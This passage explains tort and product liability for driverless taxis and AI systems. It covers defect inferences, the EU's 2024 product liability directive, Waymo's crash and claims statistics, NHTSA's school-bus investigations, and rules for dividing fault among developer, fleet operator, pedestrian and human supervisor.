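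Florida has its own version, the Cassisi inference, named after the 1981 appeals decision *Cassisi v. Maytag*. In most cases, if a product malfunctions during normal use and injures someone, jurors may infer that it was defective when the company sold it. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, describes how the inference helped Robert Hetsler, who lost his hands when his Ford Mustang exploded in 2017. He first said he was asleep in the parked car with the engine idling, and later said he was driving. Another company had supercharged the car before a Ford dealership sold it. Experts never determined the cause, though one theory was that leaking brake fluid had ignited.

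A jury awarded Hetsler $103 million in 2024. Ford appealed, arguing that the judge should not have told jurors about the inference and that no evidence showed a defect had caused the explosion. A Florida appeals court upheld the award on July 31, 2026. The decision shows how valuable the inference can be, but it is weaker support for extending the rule to software, because the judges focused on flaws in Ford's legal arguments, which they called insufficient and misleading. The case was also costly, eventually involving more than 40,000 pages of documents.

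Negligence law has a similar doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, usually when the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. The majority relied on it in *Escola*, the exploding-bottle case. Casey argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that courts should use the doctrine for robots too, so that a victim need not explain the code. The doctrine suits driverless taxis in one respect, because the passengers do not touch the controls.

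The difficulty is deciding whose carelessness the jury should infer. If a driverless taxi hits a stationary person in daylight, jurors can easily conclude that the taxi drove carelessly, which is enough for a claim under the reasonable-driver standard. It is harder to conclude that its engineers were careless, because careful engineers also release systems that sometimes fail.

Courts can be wary of inferring negligence even when the driver is human. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike tipped over and injured his passenger. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer the rider's negligence unless he proved otherwise.

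### Does a rare error speak for itself?

An exploding bottle pointed to a defect because sound bottles almost never explode. A well-designed driving policy will still occasionally fail to detect someone, so a taxi's failure to brake doesn't justify the same inference, even though it is also rare.

A crash alone may not make it more likely than not that a taxi's driving policy was defective. Suppose one taxi in ten runs a defective policy, and that those taxis hit a pedestrian five times in 100,000 dusk crossings, compared with once in 100,000 for taxis with a well-designed policy. In a million crossings, the well-designed taxis handle 900,000 and cause nine crashes, while the defective ones handle 100,000 and cause five. Only 5 of the 14 crashes, or 36 percent, involve a defective policy, even though it is five times as dangerous.

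If the well-designed policy instead failed only once in 10 million crossings, it would cause an average of 0.09 crashes in its 900,000 crossings, against five from the defective policy. About 98 percent of crashes would then come from the defective policy. Accelerating into a person standing in plain view is probably an error that well-designed taxis make this rarely. Courts probably can't assume the same about braking late for a faint shape at dusk, at least until they know how often good systems make that mistake.

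The reach of the malfunction rule also depends on how a court defines the taxi's function. Defining it as never hitting anyone would lead to Geistfeld's perfection tax. A narrower definition, such as stopping for people the taxi's sensors can clearly detect, would limit the rule to failures that competent developers have largely eliminated.

### The European Union's new directive

European Union lawmakers have dealt with the problem of proof through *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, as its 1985 predecessor did, and adds rules for software and AI. The directive originally covered products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that to "after 8 December", so products released on December 9 are also covered. Older products stay under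 the 1985 directive.

Article 4 defines software as a product, and under the directive's introductory recitals this holds whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. AI developers count as manufacturers. So does a company that builds a product for its own use, so a developer running its own taxis cannot avoid liability on the ground that it never sold one. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business, but a carmaker that builds such software into a vehicle is liable for its defects.

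Only people, not companies, can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. An invasion of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The victim does not have to propose an alternative design. But the article sets no acceptable failure rate, so a court would still have to decide how reliably the public may expect a taxi to detect someone at dusk.

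Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. A developer therefore could not defend itself by saying that the taxi had learned on its own to brake late. But most driving policies change only when their developers send out new versions, so the directive's rules on updates also matter.

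### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. Article 9 limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and lets courts protect trade secrets. Courts can also require the developer to present complicated evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Under the recitals, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying available evidence. That could plausibly include a summary of the taxi's dusk tests, but the text does not clearly cover retraining the policy or running new simulations.

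Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in five situations. The table shows how they apply to the taxi.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The developer withholds its dusk tests |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | Defect | The taxi lacks a legally required data recorder |
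| An obvious malfunction causes the damage in ordinary conditions | Defect | The taxi accelerates into a person in plain view |
| A defective product causes damage typical of its defect | Causal link | A court has found that the policy misses people at dusk, and the taxi hits one |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Nobody can explain the late braking, but replays point to the policy |

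The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, so the directive has the same limits as the American inference, and late braking at dusk may not count as an obvious malfunction.

The last row will probably matter most for trained systems. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make proof harder. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. This is a real concession in Europe, where national courts often demand a high degree of probability, though it may sound no easier than the American rule, which normally requires only that a fact be more likely than not. A replay like the one in which the modified policy prevented 80 percent of collisions could help to show a likely causal link.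 The directive reduces the need for experts but does not remove it, and someone with a small claim might still struggle to pay for such a replay.

A victim may also be able to rely on an earlier case, because the recitals say that a court should be able to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. It seems reasonable to treat taxis running the same release as one series, though courts have yet to decide that.

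### Updates, defenses and careless victims

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. Article 11 removes this defense when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can send updates. If the taxi braked properly in January and a February update made it brake late, the developer is liable for that defect. This rule avoids much of the difficulty in American law of fixing a time of sale for a product that keeps changing.

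A major update can also count as a new product. The directive normally ends liability ten years after a product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but a substantial modification starts a new period. Continuous learning can count as such a modification. A taxi already in service on December 8 might come under the new rules if a later version of its policy creates a hazard and changes its performance in a way the developer's original risk assessment did not foresee.

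Under Article 7, a court cannot find a product defective solely because the manufacturer released an improved product or update. A victim can still use the newer policy as part of the evidence. In a U.S. federal court, however, a plaintiff may be unable to use a post-crash update as evidence at all.

The developer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the product. This means the most advanced accessible knowledge, not just what the company's own engineers knew. The two sides will dispute this defense when failures are rare. A developer might say that no feasible tests would have revealed the dusk problem, and the victim might answer that running standard tests for longer could have found it.

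Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example by neglecting to install an update. Another party's fault does not reduce what the developer owes. Suppose a court finds the injured person 20 percent responsible for a $1,000,000 loss, a speeding driver 30 percent and the defective taxi 50 percent. If the court reduces the award by the injured person's share, the developer owes $800,000, and how much the developer can recover from the speeding driver depends on national law. When several businesses are liable under the directive for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them.

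A company is not liable under the directive merely for running a taxi. A victim who blames the operator for sending cars onto dark streets would need a claim under national law, unless the operator also imported the taxi or substantially modified its software. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, who argued for a renewed European approach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over bringing the rules back.

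### Which countries have adopted it?

The directive requires each of the 27 member states to put its rules into national law by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey written less than four months before the deadline, found that three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. In September, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed the same three states as finished.

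Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, would vote on its bill on October 8, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the bill passed that week. Parliaments in at least four countries have now approved the changes. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, five days before the deadline.

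The national versions will also differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland will not allow the defense for undiscoverable defects, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. In countries that miss the deadline, an injured pedestrian generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but cannot use it to override a national statute that clearly conflicts with it.

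## Does a good overall safety record excuse a particular crash?

A developer sued over the dusk crash would want the jury to consider its taxis' overall safety record. This argument has some logic when the driver is a trained policy. Every taxi in the fleet runs the same weights, which make millions of driving decisions, and Geistfeld would judge those decisions together as a single design. Making the developer pay for each error could also slow a technology that saves lives. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

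Critics reply that courts have never excused a careless act because the person was usually careful. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driver with a perfect 40-year record who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. The record may reduce the penalty, but it does not change who was at fault. They argue that saving 1,000 lives would not excuse someone for a homicide either.

Liability for individual crashes discourages safer fleets less than it might seem to, because a safer fleet has fewer crashes to pay for. If human drivers cause 100 careless crashes over some distance and an automated fleet causes 18, the fleet's developer pays for 18. Excusing those as well would reward the developer twice for the same safety record and leave it less reason to prevent them. The concern about deterrence is stronger when the damages bear little relation to the injury, as with a very large punitive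 award.

### What the crash statistics show

Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, because other companies release few or no mileage figures. Waymo's researchers published peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers in 2024 and 2025, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million driverless miles respectively. The larger study divided crashes into 11 types and, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found the greatest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

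Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026. It compares the crashes it must report to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The table shows how many injury crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

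| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

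These differences are too large to be due to chance. Even the pedestrian figure, which is based on only seven Waymo crashes, has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 84 to 97 percent if the human estimate is exact. That estimate includes an adjustment for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

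The comparison has two other limits in court. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the reasonable-driver standard assumes an attentive one. Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. The comparison also combines results from many software releases, so the average could look good even if one release was dangerous.

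The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' Level 4 cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles through 2024. Their rate of such crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). The researchers still relied on Waymo for its mileage, and their judgments were subjective. About half the Waymo cars in those crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure.

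Neither comparison settles whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the Waymo cars, but they would have expected only about 1.1 at the human rate. A fleet no safer than people would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate implies about six fatal crashes, and such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Waymo says it does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

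### Insurance claims

Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, has worked with Waymo on studies of liability claims. Claims are a closer measure of legal responsibility than crash counts because people make them against someone they believe should pay. Over 3.8 million miles in an early study, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a later study of 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. In that study, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims.

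The later study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which often have features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 percent. This helps to address the concern about what Koopman and Widen call a "risk subsidy", where a safety feature hides how poorly the computer drives. In their example, automated cars have 10 percent fewer deaths than the average human-driven car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. A person driving the same car would do better than the computer.

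However, the claims studies provide little evidence about deaths, and a claim is not a finding of fault. The later study also covers less than a tenth of the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

### How a fleet can halve injuries and endanger pedestrians

In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that regulators should license automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm than human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen consider it necessary but insufficient, partly because total harm can fall while the risk to one group rises. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but in which everyone killed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

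In a hypothetical example, human drivers injure 900 people in vehicles and 100 pedestrians over a certain distance. An automated fleet injures half as many people in total over the same distance, but 150 of them are pedestrians. Its developer could retrain the policy to brake earlier for pedestrians, but the harder braking would cause 20 more injuries in vehicles.

| People injured | Human drivers | Automated fleet | Fleet after retraining |
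|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 900 | 350 | 370 |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 150 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 460 |

Retraining prevents 60 pedestrian injuries and causes 20 other injuries, a net reduction of 40. If all the injuries cost about the same, the original policy is defective under the risk-utility test whenever retraining costs less than those 40 injuries. The fleet is already twice as safe as human drivers, which Geistfeld thinks might be enough to protect its manufacturer. But an injured pedestrian doesn't benefit from the fact that 550 people in vehicles escaped injury, and the developer could have protected more pedestrians while keeping most of that benefit.

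Waymo's record shows no such shift toward pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as groups, but the numbers become unreliable as the groups get smaller. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on only three crashes. The confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been far below the human one or more than three times as high. Waymo's later figure of nine injury crashes, against an expected 65, is more reassuring. Children boarding school buses are a much smaller group, and neither study measures the risk to them.

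### The school-bus investigations

NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17 after media reports of an incident. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the behavior to a change in how its software predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, a car waiting for a stopped bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions.

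Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. By then the company had already updated every affected car. Neither the comparison with human drivers nor the fleet's low crash rate prevented the recall.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop running its cars during student pickup and drop-off. NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. If one of the cars had hurt a child, such a pause would be an obvious precaution for a plaintiff to propose.

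The incidents continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, three of them before the car sent its query. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

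Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further incident on March 25. In the inquiry into the remedy that it opened on November 6, NHTSA will also look for the cause of the later incidents. Opening the inquiry doesn't mean that NHTSA found the remedy had failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the cars have stopped passing buses illegally, since violations can go unreported.

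Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's district recorded thousands of illegal passes in one school year, the vast majority by people. Claims Journal reports that the district had documented 19 by Waymo vehicles, and that schools in Atlanta had documented six. These counts do not show which group is more likely to pass a stopped bus illegally, because there are far more human drivers and nobody has published how many stopped buses each group encountered.

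Even a favorable rate would not make any of these passes lawful. A human driver charged with passing a bus cannot defend herself by saying that thousands of others did the same. Waymo's crash statistics would not reveal the problem either, because they don't count illegal passes in which the car hits no one.

Regulators also tend to deal with dangerous behaviors one at a time. According to NHTSA, Waymo has recalled software that could drive into closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, and restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA would have to change its approach dramatically to ban a whole vehicle because of its overall crash rate. This practice also means a good overall rate gives a company little protection against a recall.

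### What a record can prove in court

Under a reasonable-driver standard, the fleet's average safety record is almost no evidence of whether a particular taxi drove carelessly. If the log is missing, the record might help settle a dispute about what happened. American evidence rules generally don't let a person use their careful character to prove that they were careful on one occasion, but they do allow proof of a habit. Software that has stopped at 10,000 red lights out of 10,000 seems closer to a habit, though it is unclear how courts would apply these rules to a machine. If the log shows that the taxi ran the light, the other 10,000 stops don't excuse it.

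A safety record can help the developer more in a design-defect case, provided that it compares the system with the alternative the plaintiff proposes. Statistics showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers would rebut a claim that a human driver was the safer alternative, but not a claim that a better automated system was. To rebut the second claim, the developer needs results for both automated systems in the kind of scene where the crash happened and in ordinary driving, where the alternative might have caused new injuries.

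The school-bus recall would have given a plaintiff an unusually good comparison. Waymo told NHTSA that the behavior appeared only with the release of August 20, 2025. If one of the affected cars had hit a child, her lawyer could have proposed the previous release as the alternative design, since Waymo had already built it and run it on public roads. Waymo could have replied that the August release prevented other crashes, and its fleet statistics would have been relevant if it could separate the data for the two releases.

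A good record might also help a company resist punitive damages by showing that it generally took safety seriously. That argument would be weaker for a crash after December 10, 2025, when Waymo filed the recall report, because by then Waymo knew about the behavior and had told regulators that every affected car had received the remedy.

Under enterprise liability, the company compensates the injured person whatever its safety record, but the record determines how much it pays overall. An insurer, or eventually Abraham and Rabin's fund, would charge a safer fleet less per mile. The company would save money by driving more safely, without having to persuade a jury that its average record excused a particular crash.

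## Rules for dividing fault among developer, operator and victim

A jury that finds that the taxi had a defective design or drove carelessly may still have to decide how much of the loss the developer should pay. Suppose the fleet company that operates the taxis sent them out at dusk despite the developer's warning that the driving policy was weak in dim light, and the pedestrian was looking at a phone. The jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 20 percent to the fleet company and 30 percent to the pedestrian. If the loss is $1,000,000, the pedestrian could recover $700,000 or nothing, depending on the state.

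### When the victim is partly at fault

Under contributory negligence, a victim whose own carelessness helped cause the injury recovers nothing. The pedestrian would recover nothing, whether 30 percent or 1 percent at fault. *Dividing Responsibility* (Votruba, 2020) traces the rule to an 1809 English decision. Critics disliked it, the paper explains, because it let a very careless defendant escape liability over a plaintiff's small mistake, and it may have tempted jurors to call a slightly careless plaintiff blameless. Between 1969 and 1984, 37 states replaced the rule. By 2019 only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still had it in some form, though the District lets most pedestrians hit by vehicles recover unless they were mainly to blame.

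Comparative fault reduces the award instead. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California adopted the pure version, which reduces the award by the victim's percentage of fault, however high. Under this rule, the pedestrian recovers $700,000 and would still recover $450,000 if 55 percent at fault. Votruba counted 12 states with the pure rule in 2019, including California, Arizona and Florida. Florida switched to a modified rule in 2023.

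Most states use a modified rule, which bars recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches a cutoff. In ten states on Votruba's list, including Georgia, a victim with 50 percent of the fault recovers nothing. In 23 others, including Texas, a victim can recover with 50 percent but not with 51.

| Rule | Pedestrian 30% at fault | Pedestrian 50% at fault | Pedestrian 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
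| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pure comparative fault | $700,000 | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| Modified, as in Georgia | $700,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Modified, as in Texas | $700,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |

Votruba asked people to read about a car crash and divide the responsibility. Their answers varied widely, and they preferred multiples of ten. If jurors do the same, 50 percent will come up often, and a pedestrian with that share would get $500,000 in Austin and nothing in Atlanta. Because Texas has a cutoff, persuading a jury there to move the pedestrian from 50 to 51 percent would save the defendants $500,000, compared with $10,000 in California, which has none.

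Most states with a fault cutoff for recovery compare the victim's fault with the combined fault of all defendants. Wisconsin compares it with each defendant's fault separately, so a pedestrian who is 30 percent at fault could recover from the developer that is 50 percent at fault, but not from a negligent fleet company that is 20 percent at fault.

### When a defendant cannot pay

Suppose the fleet company is insolvent and has no insurance. Under several liability, the developer pays only its own 50 percent, or $500,000, and the pedestrian never receives the fleet company's $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian can collect the whole $700,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover $200,000 from the fleet company. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes Pennsylvania's traditional version, in which a plaintiff could collect the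 entire judgment from one wrongdoer but could not then collect again from the others. Pennsylvania has since limited the rule mainly to defendants with at least 60 percent of the fault.

States have devised many such compromises. The American Law Institute's Restatement volume on apportionment (2000) sets out five versions instead of choosing one. One spreads an insolvent defendant's share over everyone else, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and similar losses. The table applies these rules to the pedestrian's loss of $800,000 in medical bills and lost earnings plus $200,000 for pain.

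| Rule | Developer pays | Pedestrian loses because the fleet company cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Reallocation in proportion to fault | $625,000 | $75,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $660,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $700,000 | Nothing |

Joint and several liability can seem unfair to a wealthy defendant with a small share of the fault. If the developer were insolvent instead, the fleet company would owe $700,000 for 20 percent of the fault. But someone has to bear the unpaid share, and the pedestrian may be less able to do so than a company that helped cause the injury. The choice of rule matters less when one company both develops and runs the taxis, as Waymo often does.

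### Why the AI gets no share

A jury cannot assign a percentage of fault to the driving policy, because it is not a legal person. The policy also owns nothing, so any share assigned to it would be uncollectible, like an insolvent defendant's. If a jury could assign it half the fault in a state with several liability, the pedestrian would lose $500,000. Widen and Koopman's "computer driver" approach avoids this problem because the manufacturer pays for any fault the jury finds in the computer's driving.

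California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, prevents such a gap by barring defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers the fleet company as well as the developer.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, identified no defendant that had won by arguing that an AI system, rather than the defendant, was responsible for the harm. It gave one example of an attempt, a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him.

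Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that the bill would exclude legitimate evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. The final text expressly allows such evidence, so the developer may show that the fleet company ignored its warning or that the pedestrian was looking at a phone.

The law bars a developer from arguing that the learned driving policy was responsible instead of the company. Its effect is modest, because the pedestrian must still prove a defect or negligence. It may also be hard to apply to learned behavior, because the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the policy would brake late for people in dark coats. Courts can distinguish these arguments by looking at what the developer could have learned from reasonable testing.

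### Weighing a defect against carelessness

Fault seems harder for a jury to divide in a design-defect case than between two careless drivers, because the developer can be liable for the condition of its product without having been careless. The California court addressed this problem three years after *Li*.

Kirk Daly was driving an Opel on a Los Angeles freeway at 50 to 70 mph when it struck a metal divider fence and spun. The driver's door flew open and he fell out, suffering fatal head injuries. His family sued General Motors and the companies that had distributed the car, claiming that the door latch was badly designed. The defendants presented evidence that Daly had been drunk and had neither worn his seat belt nor locked the door. The jury found for the defendants.

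In *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978), four of the seven justices of the Supreme Court of California joined an opinion extending comparative fault to strict product liability. Opponents had argued that a defect and a person's carelessness were "apples and oranges". The court conceded that jurors in such a case do not really compare two kinds of fault, and thought "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" might be a better name for what they do. But it did not think a difference in labels should prevent a fair division of the loss.

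The court relied mainly on the purposes of strict liability, which are to spare injured people from having to prove a manufacturer's negligence and to protect people who cannot protect themselves. A plaintiff keeps both benefits if a court subtracts only the part of the loss caused by the plaintiff's own carelessness. The court also doubted that manufacturers would put less effort into safety, because they cannot count on the next victim being careless. Juries had long reduced damages by percentage in maritime cases, where a shipowner could owe an injured sailor damages for an unseaworthy ship without being at fault.

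Before *Daly*, a plaintiff's ordinary carelessness did not reduce a strict-liability award in California, but knowingly accepting a risk defeated the claim completely. After *Daly*, either could reduce the award, which helped plaintiffs who had knowingly accepted a risk and hurt those who had only been careless. The court sent the family's case back for a possible new trial because jurors might have wrongly treated Daly's drunkenness and unused seat belt as a complete defense.

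For future cases, the court pointed to a verdict form from maritime law. If the form were adapted to the taxi, jurors would decide whether a defect helped cause the injury and whether the pedestrian's carelessness did too. They would write down the pedestrian's percentage of fault and the total loss, and the judge would subtract the pedestrian's share from the total.

### How a jury chooses the percentages

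Votruba points out that the rules set the consequences of each percentage but give jurors little help in choosing it. Section 8 of the apportionment Restatement lists two factors. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they knew about the risk, were indifferent to it or intended harm. The other is how strongly that conduct was connected to the injury.

The conduct factor brings back some evidence that a design-defect claim was supposed to make unnecessary. If the developer released the policy after internal tests showed it missing people at dusk, the pedestrian will want the jury to know, because that should increase the developer's share of fault. A developer that searched hard for such weaknesses and found none can argue for a smaller share.

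Jurors may need a replay of the crash to apply the causation factor to the developer's training choices, but not to see how the pedestrian contributed by looking at a phone. There is some danger that they will assign the pedestrian a larger share of the fault simply because that mistake is easier to understand.

### The human supervisor

In a car with a driver-assistance system, the jury may also have to assign a share of the fault to the driver. Carmakers argue that the driver is fully responsible because the system requires constant supervision. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, thinks the carmakers are probably wrong about both current law and what the law should be. Companies have worked hard in their marketing to make drivers trust these features, and she thinks product liability can make the companies share responsibility when that trust proves misplaced.

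Under *Daly*, a manufacturer is not responsible for injuries from an unforeseeable use of its product. But any developer can foresee that some drivers will read a phone while the car steers itself. That carelessness can give the driver a share of the fault, and it can support a claim that the developer should have monitored the driver better. *Daly* also requires jurors to judge a car's design as a whole, including its safety features, so a good monitoring system could count in the developer's favor.

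Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains why warnings alone do not keep people alert. Researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to pay attention to boring tasks, and supervision becomes harder as the automation improves. A driver would be much more alert in a car that missed half of its stop signs than in one that stopped correctly at 999 in a row. Koopman doubts that anyone in the second car would be ready to brake when it drove through the next sign.

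Koopman distinguishes limitations that a driver can understand from failures that no ordinary driver could correct. A driver can easily compensate for a system that never tries to detect traffic lights but can't reasonably be expected to catch a sudden swerve, and Koopman would treat the swerve as a design defect. He also wants the car to enforce limits such as "do not use in fog", because a driver can't tell exactly when haze becomes fog.

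Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring, for example by attaching a device to the steering wheel that imitates the pressure of a hand. A jury could reasonably assign them a large share of the fault. Koopman would still expect manufacturers to take reasonable steps against tricks that have become common.

The supervisor's share of fault can determine how much an injured bystander collects. Suppose a jury assigns 60 percent of a $1,000,000 loss to the supervising driver, who has $100,000 of insurance and no other assets, and 40 percent to the developer. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the bystander collects $500,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer must cover what the driver can't pay, and the bystander collects the full $1,000,000. The shortfall under several liability is a realistic worry, since a Florida jury assigned Tesla only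 33 percent of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash.

### Selbst's objection to blaming the user

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) examines people who rely on AI while making their own decisions, including doctors, financial advisers and supervising drivers. He wants users to keep their duty of care, because otherwise they could escape it by buying a more sophisticated computer and shifting the blame to its manufacturer. But he doubts that negligence law can still compensate injured people when the user cannot know which recommendations are wrong.

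A doctor who reasonably uses a diagnostic tool and could not have recognized its error is not negligent, so the patient has no negligence claim against the doctor. Suppose doctors working alone injure 100 patients, 60 of them through carelessness. With the tool, they injure 50, but only 5 through carelessness. The tool halves injuries, but the number of injured patients with no negligence claim against a doctor rises from 40 to 45.

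A driver supervising an automated car can usually see that it is drifting out of its lane, but may not be able to stay alert enough to respond. Selbst writes that a court could define reasonable care as extraordinary attention from anyone who chooses to use the system, or as only the attention that psychology shows an average person can manage. The stricter standard would discourage people from using the technology, while the looser one would leave more injuries uncompensated.

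The demanding standard also risks turning the driver into what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and in Elish's comparison the human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver.

Selbst's worry is most persuasive when the user is the only realistic defendant. In a car crash, the victim can also bring a design-defect claim against the developer, so a lenient standard for drivers would shift responsibility to the developer rather than eliminate it. But that happens only if the claim succeeds, which the cost of experts makes unlikely for smaller injuries.

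### The first seconds after a handover

Widen and Koopman's draft statute specifies a period, when a computer returns control to a human, during which the human cannot have any contributory negligence or comparative fault as a matter of law. The period starts when the computer asks the human to take over or when the human ignores a warning from the driver-monitoring system. Koopman puts it at 10 seconds, as quoted in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. After it ends, the human has the duty of care.

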